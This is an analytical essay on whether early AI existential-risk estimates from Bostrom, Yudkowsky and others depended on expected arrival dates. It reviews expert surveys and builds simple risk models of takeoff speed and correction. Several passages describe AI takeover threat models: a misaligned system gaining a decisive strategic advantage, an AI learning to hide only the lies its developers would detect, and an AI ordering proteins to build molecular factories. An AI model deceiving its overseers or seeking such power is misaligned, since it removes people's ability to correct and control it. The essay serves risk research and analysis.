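# Did expectations of a fast takeoff make early AI risk estimates independent of arrival dates?

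## The early risk estimates and the dates attached to them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or some other permanent loss on the same scale. Between about 2005 and 2017, the best-known arguments for taking it seriously came from two small institutions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked in Berkeley, California, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Their ideas reached a general audience with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a dense book that still became a bestseller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) noted.

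These writers argued that advanced AI was likely to end in catastrophe unless people solved some hard problems first. They expected it to be decades away, or gave a range so wide that it hardly narrowed down the date. One explanation is that they expected the dangerous period to pass so quickly, whenever it came, that the year made little difference.

Human-level AI can do roughly what people can do across most kinds of mental work, and a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all of it. The transition from the first to the second is called takeoff, and the arrival date, or "timeline", is when someone expects it to begin. The length of a takeoff is separate from its date. A takeoff could start in 2100 and last an afternoon, or start next year and last forty years. Bostrom uses "fast takeoff" for one that lasts minutes to days, which is too short for society to respond. MIRI's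 writers usually called this a hard takeoff.

The main reason for expecting a fast takeoff was the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one easier or quicker. Bostrom credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine. From outside, an explosion would look like a discontinuity, a jump in capability well beyond what earlier progress suggested. It might also give one AI or project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world.

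An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. The first critical try is the first time an AI could take control if it chose to, so its motives must already be right. Preparation means the safety research and institutions in place before the transition begins.

People often confuse two ways of stating a risk. A conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that the transition happens at a stated date. A dated risk is the probability of catastrophe before a stated year, so it also depends on the chance that the transition has happened by then.

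### The expected dates

Forecasts at the time clustered around mid-century, with long tails. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked participants at a January 2011 FHI conference for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Thirty-five people replied, about 41% of those present, and their median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Answers for the 50% year ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two respondents thought such a machine would never exist.

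Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, reviewed forecasts of human-level AI in 2013 and had very little confidence in any of them. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, he suspected that the surveys over-sampled optimists. He also thought extrapolating from hardware would probably fail, because software looked like the bottleneck. He advised against being confident that human-level AI was less than 30 years away, or that it was more than 100 years away.

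The survey that mattered most for the book was a larger one. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers of 170 people, out of 549 invited in 2012 and 2013. They asked about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents then had to suppose that such a machine existed and say how likely it was that something far better than every human in most professions would follow. The medians were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. A last question asked about the long-run effect on humanity, with existential catastrophe as the worst of five options. The answers by group:

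| Group (replies) | Median year for a 50% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43) | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (72) | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers (26) | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors (29) | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
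| All (170) | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

The combined figures depend heavily on people at the general-intelligence conferences, who had gathered because they wanted to build human-level AI and who supplied more than two fifths of the replies. Some people declined to answer on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

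Still, the 50% dates span only a decade, while the mean probability of catastrophe varies fourfold, and the two groups that gave more weight to a quick passage to superintelligence also gave more to catastrophe. Four groups can't establish much, particularly when they differ in many other ways. The two more pessimistic groups were also more theoretical, and had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised. But the results are roughly what we would expect if beliefs about takeoff affected their risk estimates more than beliefs about dates did.

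Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts gave a fast takeoff a low probability. Their question tests this only loosely, because it asked about a takeoff within two years, while Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes or days. But anyone who expected a takeoff of hours should have given a high probability, and few did.

Bostrom and MIRI both gave more weight to late arrival dates than the surveyed experts did, and both thought a fast takeoff more likely. Bostrom thought that a 10% chance of no human-level machine by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. MIRI wrote in its FAQ that most of its researchers roughly accepted the survey's 10% and 50% dates but thought AI could arrive significantly later than 2080. Bostrom also gave a higher probability than the respondents did to superintelligence arriving relatively soon after human-level AI, and MIRI's researchers expected machines to pass humans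 quickly once they came near human ability. In a later review of the field, the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also described Yudkowsky as expecting a fast takeoff.

The most worried people in the debate did not have the earliest dates, and one group with early dates was mostly unworried about extinction. Alexander Kruel, a blogger, interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and 2012. The twenty who gave full answers on timing had medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). The middle date, for a 50% chance, is earlier than in the other surveys. Yet most of those interviewed found human extinction from AI implausible, even though Kruel asked about "badly done" AI that could modify itself and was not provably safe. One put the chance below 1%, and another put it at zero and called the idea ludicrous. Late dates cannot explain these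 answers, because the question assumed that such AI already existed.

### Setting the dates aside

Bostrom says in the preface to *Superintelligence* that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI is near, or that anyone can predict precisely when one might come. Bostrom thought it only "somewhat likely" that one would come this century. The opening chapters discuss timing, and most of the book concerns what happens afterwards. In Chapter 1, Bostrom observes that the expected date has receded by a year every year since the 1940s, and that twenty years is a convenient distance for a prediction because it is near enough to get attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe.

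Yudkowsky went further, and also gave a date. A 2013 report on the mechanics of an intelligence explosion puts his median at around 2035 and that of Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher, at around 2080. Both had very broad ranges, but Yudkowsky thought the gap between them too large to ignore. When a reader asked online for the calculation behind 2035, the person who replied offered to remove the specific years and say only that the two medians were 45 years apart. This was evidently Yudkowsky, since he was offering to edit the report. He added that trying to time the explosion was in many ways "a huge distraction", though the probability distribution was important.

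That exchange is good evidence that the argument did not depend on the 2035 date, since two colleagues who shared most of the argument could differ by 45 years and treat the difference as a side issue. It does not show that dates were irrelevant to everything. The same reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's date affected how resources were divided between MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and the respondent conceded the point.

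MIRI was also interested enough in arrival dates to commission a collection of public predictions. In the cleaned-up version described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median prediction is that human-level AI becomes more likely than not in 2037. Dates mattered for deciding what to do first, but the case for expecting disaster did not depend on them.

### The risk figures

Most of the early texts contain no risk figures. *Superintelligence* gives no probability for catastrophe or for the steps of the argument leading to it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a formal reconstruction of the book's reasoning, states the central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, which is "itself a serious possibility". "Default" suggests a probability well above 50% if nobody intervenes, but "plausible"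 weakens that, so a reader could come away from the book with an estimate of 10% or of 80%. Neither word is tied to a date. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, is more tentative, saying that a transition "could potentially" happen very quickly and "could potentially" lead to extinction.

Extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seemed more likely to Bostrom than to the respondents in the expert survey, and a balanced outcome less likely, but he didn't say by how much. In 2002, he had put the chance of existential disaster at 25% or more, but that estimate covers every cause, not only AI.

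The figures are scattered through conference polls, interviews and blog comments. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the earliest poll of the period, which collected the guesses of people at an Oxford conference that July. Aird (2020) later gathered many other estimates into a public database. Robert Wiblin wrote the 2017 profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Rob Bensinger of MIRI published a rough account of researchers' opinions the same year. Some years later, he commented on a 2014 photograph that recorded estimates by FHI staff.

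| Year and source | Figure | What it is a probability of | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, conference participants (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 5% (median) | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | Before 2100 |
| 2012–13, expert survey (Müller and Bostrom) | 18% (mean) | Existential catastrophe, given human-level AI | None |
| 2014, Stuart Armstrong of FHI (Aird) | 33% to 50% | Humanity does not survive AI | None |
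| 2014, FHI staff (Bensinger's reading) | Under 10% for most | Extinction caused by AI | Apparently this century |
| 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong (Aird) | 0 to 10% | Civilisation collapses for good, or everyone dies | 100 years |
| 2017, survey of AI experts (Aird) | 5% | Extremely bad long-run effect of human-level AI | None |
| 2017, 80,000 Hours (Wiblin) | 1% to 10% | "Serious catastrophe" caused by machine intelligence | 100 years |
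| 2017, safety researchers (Bensinger's account) | Over 10% for at least 80% of them | Unsolved safety problems cause a permanent, drastic loss of value | None |

Many of these estimates are modest, at least compared with the prose around them. Every estimate with a time limit is 10% or lower, while those without one range from 5% to 50%. The comparison is rough because different people were answering different questions, but a limit of a century should lower an estimate if the respondent thinks AI may take longer than that.

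Armstrong gave estimates both with and without a time limit. In a 2014 interview, Armstrong first gave humanity a two-thirds chance of surviving AI, then lowered it to 50% for an "actually superintelligent" one, adding that the number fluctuated a lot. A year later, a report Armstrong wrote with Dennis Pamlin put the risk from AI at 0 to 10% over the next hundred years. Armstrong may have become more optimistic, or Pamlin may have favored a lower figure. It seems at least as likely that the estimates differ because only the second accounts for the chance that such an AI isn't built within the century.

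The 2008 poll has the same ambiguity. Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask how likely superintelligent AI was before 2100, so nobody can derive a conditional risk from the 5%. They also warn readers to treat the answers with caution, because they left out non-responses, some of which may have meant zero. Most participants did not specialise in AI.

In the poll, the median chance that war would cause a million deaths before 2100 was 98%, compared with 30% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction. For superintelligent AI, the medians were 10%, 5% and 5%. Medians for separate questions need not describe any one person's beliefs, but taken at face value, these imply that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would also cause human extinction. Participants seem to have been picturing a single event from which nobody would recover.

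Bensinger took the FHI photograph to suggest that most staff in 2014 would have given AI-caused extinction a probability below 10%, but he named two ways in which that reading could mislead. Staff might have expected permanent catastrophes that fell short of extinction, or they might have thought AI quite likely to destroy the world but unlikely to arrive this century. In the second case, their estimate of the risk this century would be low even though their estimate of the risk if AI arrived was high.

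By 2017 people were arguing about the figures themselves. Bensinger, whose estimate rested on private conversations and correspondence, complained to 80,000 Hours that a range of 1% to 10% left out what most specialists believed. (Bensinger later took the range to be the median view of the organisation's staff after they had talked to experts.) Bensinger also thought that writers usually published the low end of their range because it was easier to defend. In a later discussion someone else offered to bet against the claim about the 80%, and doubted that it had been true in 2017 either. A poll of the field would also be biased in the other direction, because people who think AI will probably kill everyone are more likely to work on AI safety.

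Estimates as pessimistic as the prose are hard to find in these years. One commenter quotes Muehlhauser as writing that many AI safety experts were "roughly speaking, 65%-85% confident" that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. The quotation is undated and doesn't name the experts, but if it is accurate, some of those closest to the argument privately held conditional estimates several times higher than any in the surveys. The best-known very high estimates came later, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, put the chance of survival near zero, as *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* recounts.

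The severe part of the early forecast was mostly a conditional claim, made in words, that we should expect the worst if the transition comes before anyone has solved the problem. Bostrom could move probability from 2075 to after 2100, and Yudkowsky's and Shulman's dates could differ by 45 years, yet none of them changed that claim. For most dangers, a delay of several decades would be good news because people would use the time, so the question is why this forecast could stay severe without a date.

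## When a risk estimate depends on the arrival date

A dated risk mixes two judgements, one about when the transition will begin and one about how badly it is likely to go. To find the risk by some year T, take every year up to T, multiply the chance that the transition begins in that year by the chance of catastrophe if it does, and add up the results:

D(T) = Σ f(t) · r(t), summed over all years t up to T

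Here f(t) is the chance of arrival in year t, r(t) is the conditional risk for that year, and D(T) is the dated risk. The sum assigns each catastrophe to the year the transition begins. That makes no difference if takeoff lasts an afternoon, but if it lasts forty years, some of the catastrophes it counts would happen after T.

If *r* is the same for every year, the dated risk is *r* times the chance that the transition has begun by T. If *r* is 0.5, someone who sees a 95% chance of arrival by 2100 should put the risk by 2100 at 47.5%, and someone who sees a 60% chance should put it at 30%. But if both are certain that the transition will come eventually, both should put the eventual risk at 50%, because they disagree only about when the transition will come.

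The median answer of 5% in the 2008 Oxford poll is consistent with very different estimates of the risk if superintelligence arrives. By the same arithmetic, it implies a conditional risk of 10% for someone who thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving before 2100, and 50% for someone who gave it one chance in ten.

Now suppose *r* is 0.8 if the transition begins before 2060 and 0.2 if it begins later. Someone who puts 70% of the probability on the earlier period gets an eventual risk of 62%, and someone who puts only 30% there gets 38%. Here the dates affect how large the danger is as well as when it comes. An estimate is independent of arrival dates if moving probability from early years to late ones doesn't change the eventual risk. In general, that is true only if *r* is flat, or nearly flat, across the years in which arrival is plausible.

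### State risks and step risks

In Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. Asteroids pose a state risk, as do snipers to a soldier whose head is above the parapet. A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 4% over 45 years and nearly 10% over a century. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends once the transition is over. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast does not halve it.

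Bostrom thought that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if takeoff is fast. The danger might then be much the same whether takeoff lasts twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. This comparison concerns how long the transition lasts, not when it starts. Bostrom adds in the same sentence that the size of the risk would depend on what preparations people had made. Someone crossing a minefield would be safer waiting for a mine detector, even though sprinting wouldn't help. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk*, there is likewise no presumption for or against postponing a step risk.

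Bostrom also noticed that a flat *r* is an assumption, and he doubted it. Superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as asteroids and future weapons, which might be a reason to want it soon. He replied that this argument assumes creating it is equally risky whenever it happens. He expected the risk to decline significantly over several decades, partly because researchers would have longer to work out how to control such a system. Since present state risks seemed low, a decade's delay would add little danger and might make creating superintelligence considerably safer.

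Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) expresses this trade-off as an equation. Humanity has to survive the background risk until superintelligence arrives and then survive the transition, so its overall chance of survival is the product of those two probabilities. Each year of waiting adds background risk, so waiting helps only while the chance of a safe transition grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly background risk. In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and *r* shrinks by 10% a year, so waiting helps until *r* falls to about 1%. If *r* stays constant, waiting only lowers the overall chance of survival.

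People who want to delay superintelligence to make it safer must therefore believe that *r* falls with time. Bostrom gives one other reason for delay. If a future step were certain to cause catastrophe, we should put it off so that more generations could live first, though he thought such certainty too pessimistic.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch from the standpoint of people now alive, who will die of ordinary causes if they wait too long. He assumes that the risk at launch declines as safety work advances. When that work goes very slowly, he usually finds it best to launch early, because waiting reduces the risk so little. But if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, he finds it best never to launch.

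### The parts of the conditional risk

To see where takeoff comes in, we have to take *r* apart. Let *m* be the chance that the first dangerous system, the one that gets the first critical try, is misaligned. Let *s* be the chance that takeoff is too fast for anyone to correct a misaligned system, and let ρ (rho) be the chance that correction fails in a slower takeoff. A misaligned system leads to catastrophe if nobody has time to correct it, or if people have time and fail:

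r(t) = m(t) · [s + (1 − s) · ρ]

This is crude because it treats misalignment as all or nothing. It also leaves out people who misuse an obedient AI, and the possibility that the first system powerful enough to be dangerous is safe but a later one isn't. But it is enough to separate the effect of takeoff from the effect of preparation.

For illustration, let *m* be 0.8, *s* be 0.9 and ρ be 0.3. The part in brackets is then 0.93, and *r* is 0.744. If we become much less confident in a fast takeoff and cut *s* to 0.2, *r* falls to 0.352. If we keep *s* at 0.9 but preparation halves *m*, *r* falls to 0.372. With these numbers, the two changes lower *r* by about the same amount.

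A recent proposal is meant to lower both *m* and *s*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare, which would lower *m*. His co-author Thomas Larsen wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year. That would lower *s* by leaving time to notice and fix mistakes.

A later arrival date might reduce the risk by either route. Researchers would have more time to learn how to build an aligned system, which would lower *m*. Governments and companies might also get better at catching and correcting a misaligned one, which would lower ρ. The table shows what happens to *r* if a later date halves one or both:

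| Effect of the later date | *r* if a fast takeoff is likely (*s* = 0.9) | *r* if it is unlikely (*s* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.744 | 0.352 |
| Halves ρ | 0.732 | 0.256 |
| Halves *m* | 0.372 | 0.176 |
| Halves both | 0.366 | 0.128 |

When a fast takeoff is likely, better correction hardly helps, because with *s* at 0.9 nobody gets the chance to use it nine times out of ten. Better preparation helps more than it does when a fast takeoff is unlikely. Halving *m* reduces *r* by 0.372 when *s* is 0.9, and by only 0.176 when *s* is 0.2. The proportional reduction is the same, but the risk starts out higher when *s* is 0.9 because fewer of the misaligned systems would have been corrected later.

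This is a problem for the simplest version of the fast-takeoff explanation. Expecting a fast takeoff removes one reason the arrival date would matter but strengthens another. The estimate is independent of the date only if *m* is also nearly flat, meaning that a system built in 2080 is almost as likely to be misaligned as one built in 2030, despite fifty more years to prepare. Someone might believe this for reasons other than takeoff speed, such as thinking the problem is too hard for any foreseeable method or expecting nobody to work on it seriously until too late.

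The speed of takeoff may depend on the arrival date. For instance, if computers keep improving for decades before someone writes the necessary software, takeoff might be faster. A later date would then raise *s*, which could offset some of the benefit of the extra preparation.

A fast takeoff could still produce a weaker kind of independence by itself. Most of the early forecasts were in words, and a word like "likely" covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose preparation lowers *m* from 0.95 for an early arrival to 0.65 for a late one. With *s* at 0.9, *r* falls from 0.88 to 0.60, so catastrophe is likely at either date, and a writer can say so without giving a date and not mislead readers. With *s* at 0.2, *r* falls from 0.42 to 0.29, and "likely" is wrong at both dates.

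If *s* is high, a forecast stated in words can therefore stay severe over a long range of arrival dates even as the underlying risk falls. I think this fits *Superintelligence* better than strict independence from the arrival date does, because Bostrom expected the risk to decline and still treated catastrophe as a plausible default.

### What several corrections are worth

In a slower takeoff people may get more than one opportunity to correct a misaligned system. If they get *k* opportunities, and each attempt fails with probability *q* regardless of how the others went, then the chance that all of them fail is:

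ρ = q^k

Suppose each attempt fails about two times in three, so *q* is 0.67. Three attempts all fail about 30% of the time (0.67³ ≈ 0.30), which is the value of ρ used above. Ten attempts all fail about 2% of the time, so even poor methods offer decent protection if there is time to keep trying.

But this holds only if the failures are independent, and a single cause might defeat every attempt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach to correction has a flaw that makes every attempt fail, and that otherwise each attempt independently has a 34% chance of failing. Any one attempt still has a 67% chance of failing, as before, but the chance that three attempts all fail is now 52%, and even a hundred attempts would all fail half the time. With *m* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.2, *r* rises from 0.352 to 0.49.

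Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven safety techniques against seven ways in which techniques can fail, to see how far their weaknesses overlap. They point out that if every technique failed under exactly the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one. The same reasoning applies to attempts made one after another.

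*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes one way that repeated attempts could share a weakness. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Its behaviour would then improve without its goals changing, and penalising it again may fail for the same reason. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would catch, so developers might see fewer warnings without having solved anything.

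The speed of takeoff matters less when retries are less likely to work. Cutting *s* from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces *r* by 0.392 with ρ at 0.30, but by only 0.269 with ρ at 0.52. If correction always fails, *r* equals *m* at any speed. Someone pessimistic enough about correction can therefore give the same high estimate for a ten-hour takeoff and a ten-year one.

### Two ways for a premise to matter

Because the premises in the early estimates multiply, none of them has a fixed share of the total. We can measure a premise's effect by swapping it for a rival, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing how much the estimate changes, but the result depends on the rival and on the order of the swaps. Starting from 0.744, cutting *s* to 0.2 reduces *r* by 0.392, but by only 0.196 if we have already halved *m*.

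A premise can set the level of a risk estimate, or it can remove the estimate's dependence on arrival dates. To test for the second effect, we have to compare the risk of an early arrival with that of a late one and see whether swapping in the premise narrows the gap.

Suppose that a later date halves ρ and leaves *m* unchanged. The risk estimates for early and late arrival then differ by 0.096 when *s* is 0.2 and by 0.012 when *s* is 0.9, so expecting a fast takeoff removes almost all of the dependence on dates. If the later date also halves *m*, the estimates differ by 0.224 when *s* is 0.2 and by 0.378 when *s* is 0.9, so expecting a fast takeoff makes the date matter more. In both cases, that expectation raises the estimated risk.

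Evidence that Bostrom or Yudkowsky would have worried much less about a slow takeoff would show that expecting a fast one raised their risk estimates. To show that this expectation also made their estimates independent of the arrival date, we would need to know how much they thought additional decades of preparation could reduce the risk.

### An estimate with a date in its first premise

In Betz's reconstruction of *Superintelligence*, three premises directly support the claim that a superintelligence would probably take over: it would be able to bring the world's resources under its control, its intelligence would not determine its final goals, and almost any final goal would give it a reason to acquire resources. None of these premises includes a date. The date appears in a separate claim, that someone may well create a superintelligence this century.

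Carlsmith, who was then working at Open Philanthropy, built the date in from the start. The 2021 report estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power over people. It has six premises, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
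| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

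Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith stressed that the figures are specifically for 2070, and that they would be higher for a later date or if one assumed that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Without the first premise, the other five multiply to about 8%. Carlsmith considered all the numbers tentative. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith also warned that people may struggle to fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and so underestimate how closely the premises are related.

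If we apply the swapping test to Carlsmith's estimate and make arrival by 2070 certain, the estimate rises from 5% to 8%. The fourth and fifth premises correspond loosely to the part of the formula in brackets. They cover whether people prevent or contain the damage once misaligned systems are tempting to deploy. If both premises were certain to hold, as they might be in a takeoff that allowed no correction, the estimate would rise from 5% to about 20%. So Carlsmith's hopes about correction lowered the estimate more than his doubts about the date did. This comparison is rough, because the two premises also allow for systems too limited to do so much harm.

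Carlsmith did not need a fast takeoff to reach these figures. The report separates five ideas that are often conflated: a fast takeoff, a discontinuous takeoff, a takeoff that leaves one group far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself. Carlsmith thinks each could make an important difference but assumes none of them. The date also bears on the third premise. In explaining the 40% given to it, Carlsmith remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems want. A nearer deadline might therefore have raised that figure while lowering the one for the first premise.

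In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. He put arrival by 2070 at 85% and each of the other two premises at 95%, which gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, far above Carlsmith's estimate. If they exchanged arrival probabilities, their estimates would still be far apart. Carlsmith's would be about 7% with Soares's 85% for arrival, and Soares's would be about 59% with Carlsmith's 65%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens once such AI is possible.

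Soares's risk estimate depended on the arrival date. Most of the 23% chance he gave of avoiding catastrophe by 2070 came from the possibility of having more time than expected, and he gave much better odds when Carlsmith asked about AI that arrived after 2070. If *r* had been the same for every arrival date, the extra time would only have postponed the danger. Soares thought that an advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through its thinking alone, yet he still expected the conditional risk to fall with time. This exchange took place in 2021, so it can't establish what MIRI's researchers believed a decade earlier, but it shows that someone with one of the most pessimistic views in the field could still think the date mattered a great deal.

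## How a fast takeoff was expected to give one system control

Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave a lot of weight to a fast takeoff, which means a high *s* in the formula above. They argued that Good's intelligence explosion could put a single AI or project in control of the world.

### Good's argument and its missing assumption

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

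I. J. Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a line that opens organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this does not weaken his argument for an intelligence explosion, because none of its steps depends on when the first such machine appears.

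The main gap in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because machines can keep getting better without an intelligence explosion. If the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points and each later machine adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good needed an assumption about the size of each step. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied one, the proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

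### Bostrom's growth equation

Bostrom put the question as an equation in Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* (optimization power) is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and *R* (recalcitrance) is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, making the system smarter also increases the effort going into improving it.

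Suppose that after the crossover *O* is proportional to *I*, so that *O* = *aI*, and that *R* stays constant. Writing *g* for *a*/*R*, we get:

dI/dt = gI, so I(t) = I₀e^(gt)

This is exponential growth, in which intelligence doubles at regular intervals. Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling *I* halves *R*. If *g* is the starting rate, then:

dI/dt = gI²/I₀, so I(t) = I₀/(1 − gt)

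Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before, and the curve goes to infinity at time 1/*g*. Physical limits would stop any real machine from following it all the way, but the machine might get far beyond human level first. If recalcitrance instead rises in step with intelligence, the extra effort and difficulty cancel out, and growth is linear. The table sets *g* so that intelligence doubles once a year when recalcitrance is constant.

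| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Growth | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | Straight line | 17 months | 35 months | 69 months |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Falls in inverse proportion | Without bound after 17 months | 9 months | 4 months | 2 months |

An explosion is defined by the shape of its curve, so it can still take too long to count as a fast takeoff. Besides the fast takeoff, Bostrom describes a moderate one, which lasts months or years, and a slow one, which lasts decades or centuries. People could build and test new institutions during a slow takeoff. During a moderate one they could respond, but they would mostly be improvising, and during a fast one the outcome would depend entirely on preparations they had already made. The most explosive curve in the table takes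 17 months, so it is a moderate takeoff. For the same curve to take two days, the AI would have to start out improving about 260 times faster.

Bostrom therefore needed reasons to expect very rapid improvement, and he looked for them mainly in low recalcitrance, meaning that the system would be easy to improve. An AI that had just learned to read with understanding could work through the world's libraries at machine speed. It might be able to use far more computers than it started with (a hardware overhang). Or researchers might find one crucial insight after everything else was in place, taking a system from useless to highly capable in a single step.

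### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which also gave his 2035 median, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the problem as one of investment. He asked how large the return is when an AI uses its thinking to become better at thinking, and how soon the AI can reinvest that return.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom released neutrons that split, on average, 1.0006 further atoms. Because some of those neutrons came out after a delay, the reaction took two minutes to double. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows why the speed of growth depends as much on the time between rounds as on the return from each. An AI that can improve by rewriting its own software benefits much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky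 did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI.

He described three cases:

- In an intelligence fizzle, each further gain takes exponentially more effort. If 1,000 units of work return the logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9, then reinvesting those 6.9 units raises the return by less than 0.01. Progress stalls, and human workers stay cheaper than AI.
- In an intelligence combustion, AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work. Growth speeds up enormously, but across the whole economy, and people have some chance to react.
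- In an intelligence explosion, the first system with lasting returns on its own improvement pulls away from everyone, by rewriting its code and by buying or stealing computing power.

Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was the more likely outcome. His main evidence was human evolution, in which brains kept improving without needing exponentially more time. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that human brains had stayed the same while science and industry grew. An AI could use its gains to improve its own intelligence, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

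In the rest of Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI becomes clever enough to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular factories. He placed these feats after an intelligence explosion had begun, but at least the first did not require one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and it was a specialised program that could not improve itself.

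Yudkowsky thought the result of a hard takeoff would depend on the AI's goals, so he did not consider it bad in itself. He also listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things we would like to know but probably can't.

### Doubts about the growth

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, found the case for low recalcitrance weak. If reading very quickly is so useful, she asked, why would an AI reach human level without having already read most of the internet? She argued that developers would probably use every easy source of improvement, including cheap hardware, on the way to human level, and that each could be used only once anyway. She accepted that a crucial insight might come last, but thought this rarely happens on a large scale and saw no reason to expect it more in AI than in other technologies.

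Someone in the group replied that a system below some threshold might be unable to read at all, so the library would stay unused until the system crossed that threshold. But this assumes the sudden jump in ability that the library was supposed to explain. Later developments favour Grace on this point, since companies trained language models on much of the public internet years before those models could do a researcher's job.

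Grace also doubted that optimization power would rise as much as the argument requires, because many promising projects attract money and talent without growing to rival the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later discussion in the series, she asked why we should expect intelligence to explode when money, which people also invest to get more of, grows at a steady rate. One participant answered that improving one's own mind is an entirely new kind of investment. Modern growth, which looks steady to us, would look explosive to anyone from a premodern society.

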